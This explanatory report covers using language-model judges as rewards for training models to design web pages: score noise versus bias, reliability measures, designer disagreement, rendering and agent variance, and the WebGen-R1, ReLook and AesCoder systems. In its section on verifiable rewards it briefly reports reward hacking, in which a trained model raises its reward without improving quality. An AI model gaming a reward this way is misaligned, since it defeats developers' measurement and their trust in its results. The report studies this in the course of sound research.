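# Language-model judges as rewards for visual design, and the variation in their scores from run to run

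## Judge rewards, and the difference between noise and bias

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use such judges to evaluate models and also to train them, because a judge can score work that no program can check. For example, a model might write a landing page for a bakery. Software renders the page, and a VLM judge, which also accepts images, receives the screenshot with an instruction to rate the design from 0 to 100. The judge returns 72, but when the developer sends the same screenshot and instruction again, it returns 66. Those six points might not matter much in a table of results, but they matter more in training, where the score is the reward, the quantity the model is trained to increase.

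### From a score to a training update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the procedure can tell better landing pages from worse ones, nobody has to specify the ideal page.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does this by comparison. The older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and it credits an output for beating the prediction. GRPO does without the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each of them a rollout, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1*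 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, used 16. Each rollout then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model wrote four pages for the bakery and page B scored 72. The four rewards have a mean of 71 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Page | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Advantage if B scores 66 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
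| A | 78 | +7 | +1.4 | +1.59 |
| B | 72 | +1 | +0.2 | −0.65 |
| C | 70 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.09 |
| D | 64 | −7 | −1.4 | −1.03 |

Training now makes the code of pages A and B more probable and that of C and D less probable, with seven times as much weight on A and D as on B and C. When the reward covers the finished output, every token (word fragment) of a page carries the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the headline, the colours and the broken menu together. Clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Both keep the steps small, whether the reward was right or wrong.

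The last column repeats the calculation with the judge's second score for page B. Page B goes from mildly encouraged to discouraged, and page C's value also changes sign, although its score is still 70.

The advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so adding 10 points to all four pages leaves every advantage unchanged. If the judge gives all four pages the same score, such as 75, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however bad the pages are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes this point about reward functions in general.

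### Verifiable rewards and judge rewards

Developers usually use a program to set the reward when a program can check the answer. The reasoning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used rules to set rewards. A maths answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of test cases. These are verifiable rewards. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of that stage because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure. It did use learned rewards for general requests, for which it had no rule, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later training stage, because it had found that longer exposure could also lead to reward hacking.

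Those learned rewards came from reward models, which are networks that output a number directly. An LLM judge follows instructions in ordinary language and writes out its verdict, so a developer can give it a new task by rewriting the prompt. One form of verdict is a pointwise score, a number for a single output, like the 72 above. Another is a pairwise comparison, which picks the better of two outputs and sometimes allows a tie. DeepSeek's training data drew on both kinds of judgement. For helpfulness, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order assigned at random. For safety, the reward model learned from single answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

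A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the order button is visible without scrolling" or "the text stands out from its background". A holistic score is a single rating of overall quality, given without rating separate criteria.

### Quality, bias and noise

The difference between 72 and 66 is one kind of error, and it can hide another. It helps to write the score as a sum:

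score = true quality + judge bias + judge noise

Judge noise is the difference between one score and the judge's long-run average for the same output under the same settings. It changes from call to call and, by definition, averages to zero. Judge bias is the difference between that long-run average and the output's true quality. Suppose the judge would average 69 on the bakery page over a thousand calls, and the page's true quality is 61. The bias is then +8, and the two readings are 61 + 8 + 3 and 61 + 8 − 3. Averaging nine independent calls cuts the typical noise to a third of its size but leaves the bias at +8.

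The distinction between noise and bias depends on what counts as the "same settings". Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats a judging trial as a random draw that depends on the prompt template, the model, the candidate order and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Rewording the prompt can shift the long-run average, which changes the bias, and repeating one prompt a hundred times will not reveal this. Zhu (2026) notes in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement across such repeats measures only the randomness of decoding, the step in which the model samples its words.

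A judge's bias can be large even when its noise is small. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge one another's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 8.02 out of 10 with Qwen itself as judge and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. More questions would make both averages more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

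Bias in a judge harms a GRPO run when it differs between rollouts of the same prompt. If a judge adds 8 points for a dark gradient background and none for a plain one, pages with the gradient get a positive advantage on average, and training will push the model towards gradients whether or not people prefer them. A judge that scores every page two points too high doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the group mean removes the extra points.

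True quality is the hard term in the sum to measure. Zhu could set it by assembling short science answers from known facts and distractors, so that every checklist question had a correct reply. Nobody can build a web page with a known amount of beauty, so Zhu and colleagues use the mean score of their five-model panel as the reference. They acknowledge that any bias the whole panel shares becomes part of that reference, so comparing scores with it can't reveal that bias.

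For visual design, the most workable standard for measuring bias is the average rating of a stated group of people, such as bakery customers on their phones or professional designers. Different groups can give different averages. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports how closely people agreed when rating news summaries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts agreed with one another at 0.798 on factual consistency, but agreement between experts and crowdworkers never rose above 0.247 on any criterion. Those ratings were of summaries, not web pages, but taste in layout probably divides people at least as much. The same judge, with the same scores, can therefore have little bias relative to one group and a lot relative to another.

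Yes/no verdicts need extra care because random errors on single items can add up to a bias in the total. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If half the answers are right, that judge passes 60% of them. A larger test set makes the 60% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true 50%. Correcting it requires the judge's two error rates, which must be estimated from a sample that people have labelled.

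### Measures of reliability

The simplest measure of noise is the standard deviation of the scores a judge gives when it rates the same output repeatedly, which is the typical distance of one score from their average. Scores of 72, 66, 72 and 66 have a standard deviation of 3 points.

Pairwise comparisons produce verdicts instead of numerical scores, so Yagubyan measures their variation with the flip rate, the share of repeated comparisons that differ from the judge's own most frequent verdict. If ten calls give seven votes for page A, two for page B and one tie, the flip rate is 30%. The flip rate is lower than the chance that two calls disagree, which is 46% in this example. The similarly named "position flip rate" in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the share of items on which the verdict changes when the two candidates swap places, which is mainly a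 sign of position bias.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, relates the noise in a judge's scores to the differences that the judge has to detect. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. If a judge's average scores for a set of pages have a standard deviation of 6, and its noise has a standard deviation of 3, the ICC is 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8. If the same judge scores pages that are more alike, so that their average scores have a standard deviation of 3, the ICC drops to 0.5 although the judge is no noisier.

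Zhu shows how large this dependence can be, using KR-20, a related coefficient for yes/no checklists. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the spread of the items is reported with it. This matters more in GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group come from one model and one prompt, and they may well be more alike than the items in a benchmark.

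Another limit of an ICC from repeats of a single judge is that it treats any stable difference in scores as a real difference between pages, so the judge with the fixed bonus for gradients would score well on it. Bias shows up when the columns of the data come from different judges. If one judge gives three pages 60, 70 and 80 and another gives them 65, 75 and 85, the "consistency" version of the ICC is 1, because the gaps between pages match, while the "absolute agreement" version is about 0.89. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both and reading a gap between them as evidence of bias. The comparison detects only a steady offset between the judges, not a preference they share.

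Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement corrected for chance. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge answers a yes/no question about many pages, twice each, and the two rounds match on 90% of pages. If the answers split evenly between yes and no, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement. If 95% of the answers are yes, chance would produce only 9.5% disagreement, and the same 90% match gives an alpha slightly below zero. Alpha can weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 2 and a 3 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Cohen's kappa, which many of the same papers report, applies the same correction to two raters who sort items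 into categories.

### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

These statistics can describe different comparisons, depending on whose scores go into them. Comparing two rounds from the same judge measures its agreement with itself, which reflects only noise. A judge that always prefers whichever design comes first would agree with itself perfectly despite its bias. Norman and colleagues found milder cases of this combination of consistency and bias among 21 judges that they ran at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability (self-agreement over repeated runs) of at least 0.95. But when each pair appeared in both orders, so that a judge with no position bias would choose each position equally often, Qwen's verdicts split about 69 to 31 between the positions and Gemini's about 62 to 38.

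*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores for the same outputs differed two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one model. Rerunning any one of those judges would therefore have made the scores look more precise than they were. Agreement between judges is better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself, but judges can share a bias.

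Only a judge's agreement with people is evidence about true quality, and how strong that agreement looks depends heavily on the statistic. In the MT-Bench results of Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human verdict on 84.8% of comparisons, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.489. The raw percentage is further inflated because it leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. On a subset of the same benchmark, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured an alpha of 0.478 between human raters and 0.426 between humans and their best open-weight judge, Qwen3-32B. That judge falls well short of the 0.8 threshold, but it agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other. If true quality means the average view of a group, neither comparison is quite the right test, because a single rater's score is a noisy estimate of that average. The judge's scores need to be compared with the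 mean of many raters' scores for each design.

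## Why visual quality and interactivity resist pass/fail tests

A program can test a sorting function by feeding it a list and comparing the result with the right answer. A landing page has no single right answer, but a program can still check much of it. Suppose the bakery's brief asks for the opening hours, a photo of the bread, a menu that opens from a button and a form for ordering cakes. The table groups what the bakery might care about by how much of it a program can check.

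| How far a program gets | Property of the page | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the way | The page renders | Load it in an automated browser and reject a blank screenshot |
| All the way | The opening hours are there | Search the visible text |
| All the way | Nothing overflows | Compare each element's edges with its container's |
| All the way | Text stands out from its background | Compute the contrast ratio |
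| All the way | The menu button works | Click it and look for the menu |
| Part of the way | Elements line up | Compare their coordinates |
| Part of the way | The whitespace is comfortable | Measure the gaps against a spacing grid |
| Nowhere near | The eye goes to the important things first (hierarchy) | None that settles it |
| Nowhere near | The parts belong together (coherence) | None that settles it |
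| Nowhere near | The page doesn't look like every other bakery's (originality) | None that settles it |
| Nowhere near | Customers find the order form, and it responds as they expect | None that settles it |

Contrast shows how clean a check can be. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, wrote down design rules for web interfaces together with senior designers, and for contrast they took the formula of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines:

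contrast = (lighter luminance + 0.05) / (darker luminance + 0.05)

Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The contrast ratio between text and its background is the lighter luminance plus 0.05, divided by the darker luminance plus 0.05, and ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. Grey text with a luminance of 0.32 on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.37, or about 2.8, so it fails even if the client finds it elegant.

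Whitespace is harder to measure. The same rules specify gaps in multiples of 8 pixels, with 4 and 12 also allowed, and measure deviation by summing the remainders after dividing each gap by 8. A gap of 15 pixels adds 7 to the penalty and a gap of 17 adds 1, though both are one pixel from 16. A better formula would fix that, but the grid would still be a proxy for what a viewer perceives, and a page can feel cramped even when every gap fits the grid.

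Formulas of this kind also agree poorly with language models. *Characterising divergence between heuristic and language-model ratings of mobile user interface quality* (2026) reports a weighted kappa below 0.15 in 17 of 18 comparisons between the two kinds of rating. Some of the gap was a constant offset, but removing it raised the average kappa only from 0.033 to 0.072. Neither kind of rating can therefore replace the other, though these figures don't show which is closer to people's views.

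To check the last rows of the table, somebody has to look at the page or use it. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the desktop app for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, discussed this difficulty in June 2026 in the Lenny's Newsletter podcast episode *OpenAI Codex lead on the new shape of product work*. According to the Chinese transcript by 茄子 (2026), *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘*, he said that design is harder to grade than software. Checking that code compiles and does its job is quick, but teaching a model good design from bad requires human taste somewhere in the feedback loop. He noted that he isn't on the research team. He also attributed models' lag in design to labs putting more effort into skills that speed up AI research, so testability is probably not the whole explanation.

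### Why a good page has no answer key

A hundred different sorting functions can all be correct, but they all return the same list, so a test can check only that list. Web pages also vary, but people judge them on the parts that vary. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, give the example of a checkout screen on which the total is hard to find. One designer might highlight the total in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Both changes solve the problem, but a test for a coloured total would fail the second.

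Rewarding similarity to a good reference page is reasonable when the task is to reproduce a screenshot. When the task is a written brief, this reward can penalize good pages and favor bad ones. Moving the bread photo from the left half of the page to the right changes a large share of the pixels but may not change the quality. A near-perfect copy with the order button hidden behind the photo would score very well. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) considered more abstract image measures for ranking ten AI website builders. They decided against using these as the main measure because earlier work had found that they can contradict human preferences, especially for design-heavy images, and asked experts to compare the sites instead.

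Similarity also works against originality. Ambrosino recalled a period when every new website seemed to copy that of Linear, a software company whose design he admires. A model that could produce such a site would have impressed him, but it would not be a good designer if it produced the same site for every request. Nobody can detect that fault by inspecting a single page.

One bakery page can also be better than another when neither fails at anything, and a pass/fail reward cannot capture the difference. In GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from a group in which all four pages pass. A stricter pass mark helps only while some pages pass and others fail, and Deng and colleagues' results for page generation suggest there may be little room to set one. On a five-point scale calibrated to designers' ratings, seven frontier models averaged between 2.78 and 3.18. Kimi-K3 averaged 3.18 and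 won 79.5% of its head-to-head comparisons, while Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 3.09 and won 57.8%. Model judges produced both sets of numbers, so they are weak evidence about beauty, but they show that models can differ clearly in win rate when their average scores differ by less than a tenth of a point.

A page can also be poor even when each of its parts passes its test. Jung and colleagues looked for reasons why some website builders lost and noticed generic templates, with the same blue buttons on site after site and repetitive grids of cards. A blue button with white text can pass a contrast check, and a grid of cards is very well aligned. They mention "technically correct but sterile pages" as a possible failure, though they had no expert labels to show how often it decided a vote. Coherence depends on how the parts fit together. A handwritten headline and a severe black-and-white photo may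 each suit a bakery but look as if they came from different shops.

### Interaction depends on the path

A script that clicks the menu button tests one path through the page. A customer might instead fill in a cake order form, go back to check the price, and return to find the form empty. If a site offers ten controls at every step, five clicks allow 100,000 sequences, and whoever writes the script has to guess which ones matter.

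Design principles help somewhat by describing what to look for. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) adapts eight from the interface researcher Ben Shneiderman. An interface should behave consistently, give feedback for every action, bring dialogues to a clear end, prevent serious errors, leave the user in control, let actions be reversed, limit what the user has to remember and make important elements easy to find. A program can test whether a particular undo button works, but it can't as easily test whether feedback is in proportion to the action or whether something on the page will surprise people.

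Gao and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of an answer key by damaging websites on purpose. A coding agent built clones of popular sites, then edited some of them to break one principle at a time. This produced 1,707 defective versions, each of which should in principle be less usable than its original. Three of the researchers inspected 47 sites without knowing which versions were defective, and they agreed unanimously that the defective version was worse in 75% of cases. In the remaining quarter, at least one of the three did not judge the defective version worse. Because the originals had unknown faults of their own, the researchers trained on the difference between the two versions instead of giving every undamaged site a target score of 100.

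Screenshots make these problems worse because they leave out interaction. *PerceptUI* (2026) reports that every image-only judge it compares on pairs of generated websites has low agreement with people, and suggests that some preferences depend on interaction flow that a static image can't show.

### How far designers disagree

If no program can settle these questions, the natural alternative is to ask experts. The difficulty is that they give different answers.

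*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) measured this by asking 20 designers to compare designs for mobile screens. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a total of four designs for each of 100 screen descriptions, which gave six pairs per description and 600 in all. Each designer judged every pair, rating one design "better" or "much better" than the other, with no option for a tie.

On average, two designers picked the same winner 62.4% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.25, far below the usual threshold of 0.8. When the strength of the preference also had to match, agreement fell to 38.6%. Part of that drop comes from differences in how people use the scale. One participant chose the milder options 6% of the time and another 99.5%. Agreement also varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms, which have a fairly settled structure, to between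 54% and 57% for login flows, media players, camera screens and pages of terms.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in the participants' experience. The original paper describes them as professional designers with at least a year of experience, but *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), the same researchers' later account of these judgements, says they ranged from students with one design course to people with design-related jobs. Carelessness seems to explain less of the disagreement. Thirteen participants went back to the 106 most evenly split pairs, saw their earlier choices and explained them, and they kept 92.7% of those choices. Seeing the earlier choices probably made them easier to keep, so that figure somewhat overstates the participants' consistency.

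The explanations are more persuasive. Some people wanted sparse screens and others wanted more options in view. They also disagreed about light and dark themes, decorative images, and whether one large button should dominate. These preferences carried over between sets of screens. When the researchers split the prompts into random halves, how a participant weighed readability against visual polish in one half correlated with how they weighed it in the other, at a median of 0.92. For light or dark themes, the correlation was 0.53. A good part of the apparent noise in the pooled data therefore comes from stable differences in taste.

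More experienced raters and more training on the rating scale help only a little. For *AUV-Bench*, Deng and colleagues recruited 51 professional interface designers with at least three years in the industry. All first studied the same scoring guide and 40 example pages, one for each score from 1 to 5 on each of eight dimensions. Three designers then rated each of 1,395 web pages. The researchers excluded seven designers who had given the same extreme score every time.

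| Dimension | Agreement between designers (alpha) | Reliability of a three-designer average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.328 | 0.596 |
| Typography | 0.334 | 0.609 |
| Copy quality | 0.334 | 0.610 |
| Graphics and imagery | 0.346 | 0.614 |
| Visual style consistency | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| Component consistency | 0.399 | 0.672 |
| Image–text fit | 0.402 | 0.667 |
| Layout | 0.431 | 0.694 |
| Average | 0.368 | 0.637 |

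Raters still disagreed when asked about separate dimensions of quality, and even on narrower questions, such as whether the images suit the text, agreement stayed near 0.4. People also disagree when they can use the page. Gao and colleagues had 17 people with design backgrounds click through pairs of working sites and say which was more usable. They spent about 55 seconds on each pair, and alpha was 0.308 on the pairs that several people rated.

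Designers still agree to some extent about visual quality. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two panels of five designers ranked posters, logos and similar work from four image generators on nine criteria. The results ruled out random choice on every criterion. Agreement was close to that found when people rank sushi or films, and well below that for the quality of photo-style images. The rankings for typography and spatial accuracy had roughly twice as much shared signal as those for colour harmony.

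### Rankings as training data

Wu and colleagues found that this disagreement has consequences for training. They asked 21 designers at a large technology company to give feedback on generated pages by choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking up the screenshot, or revising the design themselves. Six researchers then compared pairs from each method without knowing which page the designer had favoured. When the pair was a page before and after a designer's revision, the researchers agreed with the designer's preference 76.1% of the time. Agreement was 63.6% for marked-up screenshots, 57.3% for comments, and 49.2% for rankings, which is no better than chance.

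Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to fine-tune the same code-writing model. Fine-tuning with the 1,063 rankings made the model slightly worse, and that version came last of the six they compared. The 181 marked-up screenshots produced the best version.

The low figure for designers' rankings does not show that they are worthless. The researchers had already used an automatic scorer to keep only the best 8 of every 32 pages, so the designers were choosing between similar candidates. A revised page also has an advantage that neither of two independent pages has, because somebody has just tried to improve it. The same six researchers whose agreement had served as the measure of data quality also judged the final models. But a GRPO group also contains similar candidates, so the low figure for rankings is the relevant one there.

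### What a "correct" score could be

The *AUV-Bench* figures allow a rough calculation of how many designers it takes to pin a score down. If one designer's rating has reliability r, the average of k designers has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.37, averaging the ratings of three designers gives a reliability of 0.64, which matches the table. Reaching 0.8 would take about seven designers per page, and 0.9 about sixteen. The average of three ratings is an estimate, even if a benchmark stores it to one decimal place, so a judge whose score differs from it by a few tenths may not be wrong.

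Adding more designers makes the average rating more precise, but the average may still not match any designer's opinion. A page that every designer rates 3 has the same mean as a page that half of them rate 1 and the other half 5. In the *DesignPref* data, designers' mild preferences matched the majority 66.9% of the time and their strong ones 77.7%, or roughly 70% overall. A reward that predicted the majority perfectly would therefore still contradict about three in ten individual choices. Peng and colleagues found that a model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer better than the same model trained on twenty times as much pooled data.

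A single score can be correct only as the average rating from a stated group, and the choice of group matters. Jung and colleagues note that expert taste matches lay taste only moderately. On a bakery's website, for example, a panel of designers may reward typographic refinements that customers won't notice.

### How much taste fits into rules

Design may well be easier to test than all this suggests. Somebody who calls a page messy may be reacting to seven font sizes and three different corner radii, and a script can count both. Deng and colleagues compiled rules that allow at most five type sizes and 85 characters to a line, right-align numbers in tables, fix the depth of shadow for each kind of component, and require a 6:3:1 split between primary, secondary and accent colours. They introduced 13 kinds of violation by editing a page's source code, and programs could verify both the violation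 and its repair. An LLM judge can check some of the remaining qualities by answering yes/no questions.

Training results give this view some support. One of the models Wu and colleagues compared had learned from a reward model trained without designer feedback, using only web pages with artificially introduced flaws. People still preferred its pages to those of the untrained model, and the researchers attributed this to fewer obvious mistakes, such as overlapping text. Ambrosino expects models to become quite good at design, although he thinks novelty and cultural fit will remain hard.

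Written rules still reflect somebody's taste. The *AUV-Bench* guidelines draw heavily on enterprise software conventions, where a restrained palette and a confirm button at the lower right make sense, but a design for a music festival might need neither. Sensible rules can also conflict. A common guideline sets line height at 1.5 times the font size, while Deng and colleagues prefer the font size plus 8 pixels. Both give 24 pixels for 16-pixel text, but for a 40-pixel headline the first gives 60 and the second 48, and the choice depends on how the headline looks. Colour has some of the most exact formulas in the set, yet their designers agreed least on that dimension.

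Rules seem to work best for removing bad pages. The automatic scorer that Wu and colleagues used as a filter kept many obvious failures from reaching designers. On the pages that passed the filter, designers and researchers agreed no more often than chance.

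## How a design becomes a score, and where randomness enters

The training algorithm needs one number for the bakery page. Software produces it by building the page, opening it in a browser, taking screenshots or clicking through it, sending the result to a judge, finding the grade in the judge's reply and combining that grade with other rewards. Two runs on the same code can give different results at any of these steps.

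| Step | What can differ between two runs on the same code |
| --- | --- |
| Build and render | A package fails to download, a font arrives late, or the page exceeds its time limit |
| Take screenshots | An animation or loading spinner is at a different point |
| Click through the page | The agent picks other controls, or misses a button that works |
| Reason about the page | The judge samples different words, which lead to a different grade |
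| Read out a number | A borderline impression lands on one side of a whole grade or the other |
| Combine the rewards | A step that failed for an outside reason enters the sum as a zero |

The amount of variation a developer measures depends on which step they repeat from. Sending one saved screenshot to the judge ten times misses any variation that arises before the judge starts reasoning. In training, each rollout goes through the whole chain, so rendering and clicking also add variation to its reward.

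### Rendering and screenshots

*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write multi-page websites with React, a widely used library for building interfaces. A program first checks that the output has the required files and commands. It then installs the packages the code depends on, bundles the site, starts a local server and opens the pages in a headless browser, which runs without a window. This produces screenshots and a log of errors.

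The model writes only the variable parts of a ready-made template, so the build settings and basic routing work from the start. This prevents many accidental failures, but the build still isn't fully repeatable. For example, the template allows newer compatible releases of each library, so the same code can install slightly different software a month later.

The screenshot of an animated page depends on when it is taken. Suppose the bakery's photo of bread fades in over 800 milliseconds. A screenshot taken half a second after loading shows a pale photo, and one taken after a full second shows the finished page. On a busy machine the browser may fall behind, and the later screenshot may also show a pale photo.

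*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes several steps to control this. Its browser has no network access, local copies replace outside fonts and images, and timers and animations run from fixed seeds. The browser takes three full-page screenshots, one second apart, starting once the page has loaded. The judge receives all three in one call and returns one score. The extra screenshots help the judge see whether the page moves properly, but they don't reduce the noise in its scoring, as averaging three separate scores would. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled browser may under-represent how pages vary across real devices and conditions.

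### Agents that click through the page

A developer can score interaction by giving the page to an agent, a model that chooses actions in a loop. Several systems build on WebVoyager, a framework that labels each clickable element in a screenshot with a number. The model picks an element and an action, the browser carries out the action, and the model receives a new screenshot.

Jiang and colleagues use such an agent to evaluate finished sites. In one example, the agent clicks an "About Us" link and nothing happens. It clicks again to rule out a one-off failure, then marks the test as failed. In another, it checks screenshots to confirm that a site uses light goldenrod and olive drab, finds the colours close enough and answers yes, although a program could have read the exact values from the stylesheet. Each of these decisions could go differently on another run. The team did not use agents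 for the training reward because they were too expensive and often gave noisy signals.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, made an agent part of the reward. Their system, AesCoder, is different from the similarly named AesCode. The agent lists possible interactions, ranks them by importance and tries the top three. It gives 1 point for each interaction to which the page responds correctly and 0 otherwise. If the agent itself fails, the page also receives 0.

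Suppose all three controls on the bakery page work, but the agent handles each one correctly 80% of the time. The page then gets full marks in 51% of runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and its score averages 2.4 points instead of 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Xiao and colleagues argue that agent failures partly reflect poor design, since a confusing page is harder to operate. That is plausible for an unlabelled button, but the score then measures how easily this agent can use the page, which may differ from how easily a customer can.

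The score also depends on which controls the agent tries. If the cake order form is broken, a run that tries it gives the page 2 points, while a run that tries the photo gallery instead may give it 3. Asking the agent to rank controls by importance should make its choices more consistent, though a model produces that ranking, so it may vary too.

More open-ended exploration leaves more room for variation. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) evaluate usability by having one model act as a first-time visitor who proposes tasks and attempts them. A second model compares the recorded visits to two sites and decides which site was easier to use. On a bakery's site, trying to order a cake would give the second model different evidence than only looking up the opening hours. Agreement with human annotators was 69.3% for these usability verdicts and 80.2% for predefined test cases. The researchers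 attribute the difference to the subjectivity of usability, and the visitor's path through the site may not have contributed to it.

### From the judge's prompt to a grade

A program now assembles the judge's prompt from the original request, the scoring instructions and whatever the earlier steps recorded. Jiang and colleagues send screenshots, while Li and colleagues also include the code. If the wording and images are the same on both runs, this step has added no randomness. Randomness enters again when the judge starts to write its response.

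A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns every possible token a probability and draws one. WebGen-R1 prompts its judge to write two to four paragraphs of analysis and then a grade from 0 to 5. If the first sentence of the analysis describes the bakery page as "clean", the next sentences are likely to build on that and the grade may be a 4, whereas drawing "sparse" instead may lead to a 3 for the same page. The written analysis probably helps the judge consider the criteria, but it also adds hundreds of random draws before the grade.

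The judge then has to turn its assessment into a grade. In the WebGen-R1 prompt, a 3 has a clean design that "lacks modern flair", and a 4 has a design that is "modern and visually appealing". Many pages could get either grade. A coarse scale adds noise to the scores of pages near the boundary between two grades, and elsewhere it hides both noise and real differences in quality. Suppose the judge's unrounded score for a page averages 3.5 across calls, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the judge gives only whole grades, about half the calls return 3 and half return 4, which raises the standard deviation to 0.5. For a page that averages 4.0, nearly every call returns 4. That score looks very stable, but a somewhat better page that averages 4.3 usually gets the same grade.

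A finer scale avoids some of this rounding. AesCoder's judge gives up to 40 points for following the request, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure. The prompt includes an instruction to use the full range, but the judge may not be able to distinguish a design that deserves 71 from one that deserves 73.

### Failed steps recorded as zeros

A page that doesn't render should get a low reward, but a crashed browser, a slow server or an unreadable reply from the judge can produce the same zero as a broken page. In the earlier example of four bakery pages, page B could drop from 72 to zero if it timed out because the machine was overloaded.

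| Page | Normal reward | Advantage | Reward after the timeout | Advantage after the timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 78 | +1.4 | 78 | +0.81 |
| B | 72 | +0.2 | 0 | −1.71 |
| C | 70 | −0.2 | 70 | +0.55 |
| D | 64 | −1.4 | 64 | +0.35 |

The zero lowers the group mean from 71 to 53 and raises the standard deviation from 5 to 31. Page B goes from mildly encouraged to strongly discouraged. Page D, the worst of the four, now gets a positive advantage because it scored higher than a page that failed to render. The differences in advantage between the three remaining pages also shrink to less than a fifth, so the update contains little information about which of them looks best.

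Retrying a failed step would resolve many of these cases. If the page clearly didn't cause the failure, as when the judge's service is down, leaving the page out of the group is safer than giving it a zero. A timeout is harder to classify because an endless loop in the page's own code can also cause one.

### Three training systems

The three systems combine these steps differently. All use GRPO or a close variant to train models that are small by current standards.

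| System | Models trained | Judge during training | Judge in the main visual evaluation | Rollouts per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGen-R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 16 |
| ReLook | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 |
| AesCoder | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-5 for screenshots, GPT-4o for clicking | The same two | 8 |

**WebGen-R1** gives a site no reward at all if it fails the file checks or the build. Otherwise:

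reward = visual grade + 0.1 × no errors + 0.1 × reasoning format

The visual grade is GPT-4o's score from 0 to 5. The "no errors" term is 1 if the logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise. The last term, which is not directly connected to the page, is 1 if the model put its planning inside the required tags. The maximum total is 5.2.

Error-free logs have only a tenth of the weight of the visual grade, but GRPO can amplify their effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 sites in a group get a 4 and one of them logs an error, the standard deviation is tiny, and the site with the error gets an advantage of −3.9. If the visual grades differ by whole points, the same error has little effect. The influence of the program's check therefore depends on how often the judge gives tied grades. Jiang and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for both small terms and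 got the best overall results with 0.1 for each.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 600 example sites written by GPT-4.1. They also tested each stage on its own. The figures below are for WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 website requests. The visual grades for each stage alone are calculated from the reported percentage gains.

| Training | Functional success | Sites that render without errors | Average visual grade |
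| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.59% | 30.56% | 2.73 |
| Examples only | 20.08% | 30.69% | 3.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.23% | 26.82% | 3.06 |
| Both | 29.21% | 95.89% | 3.94 |

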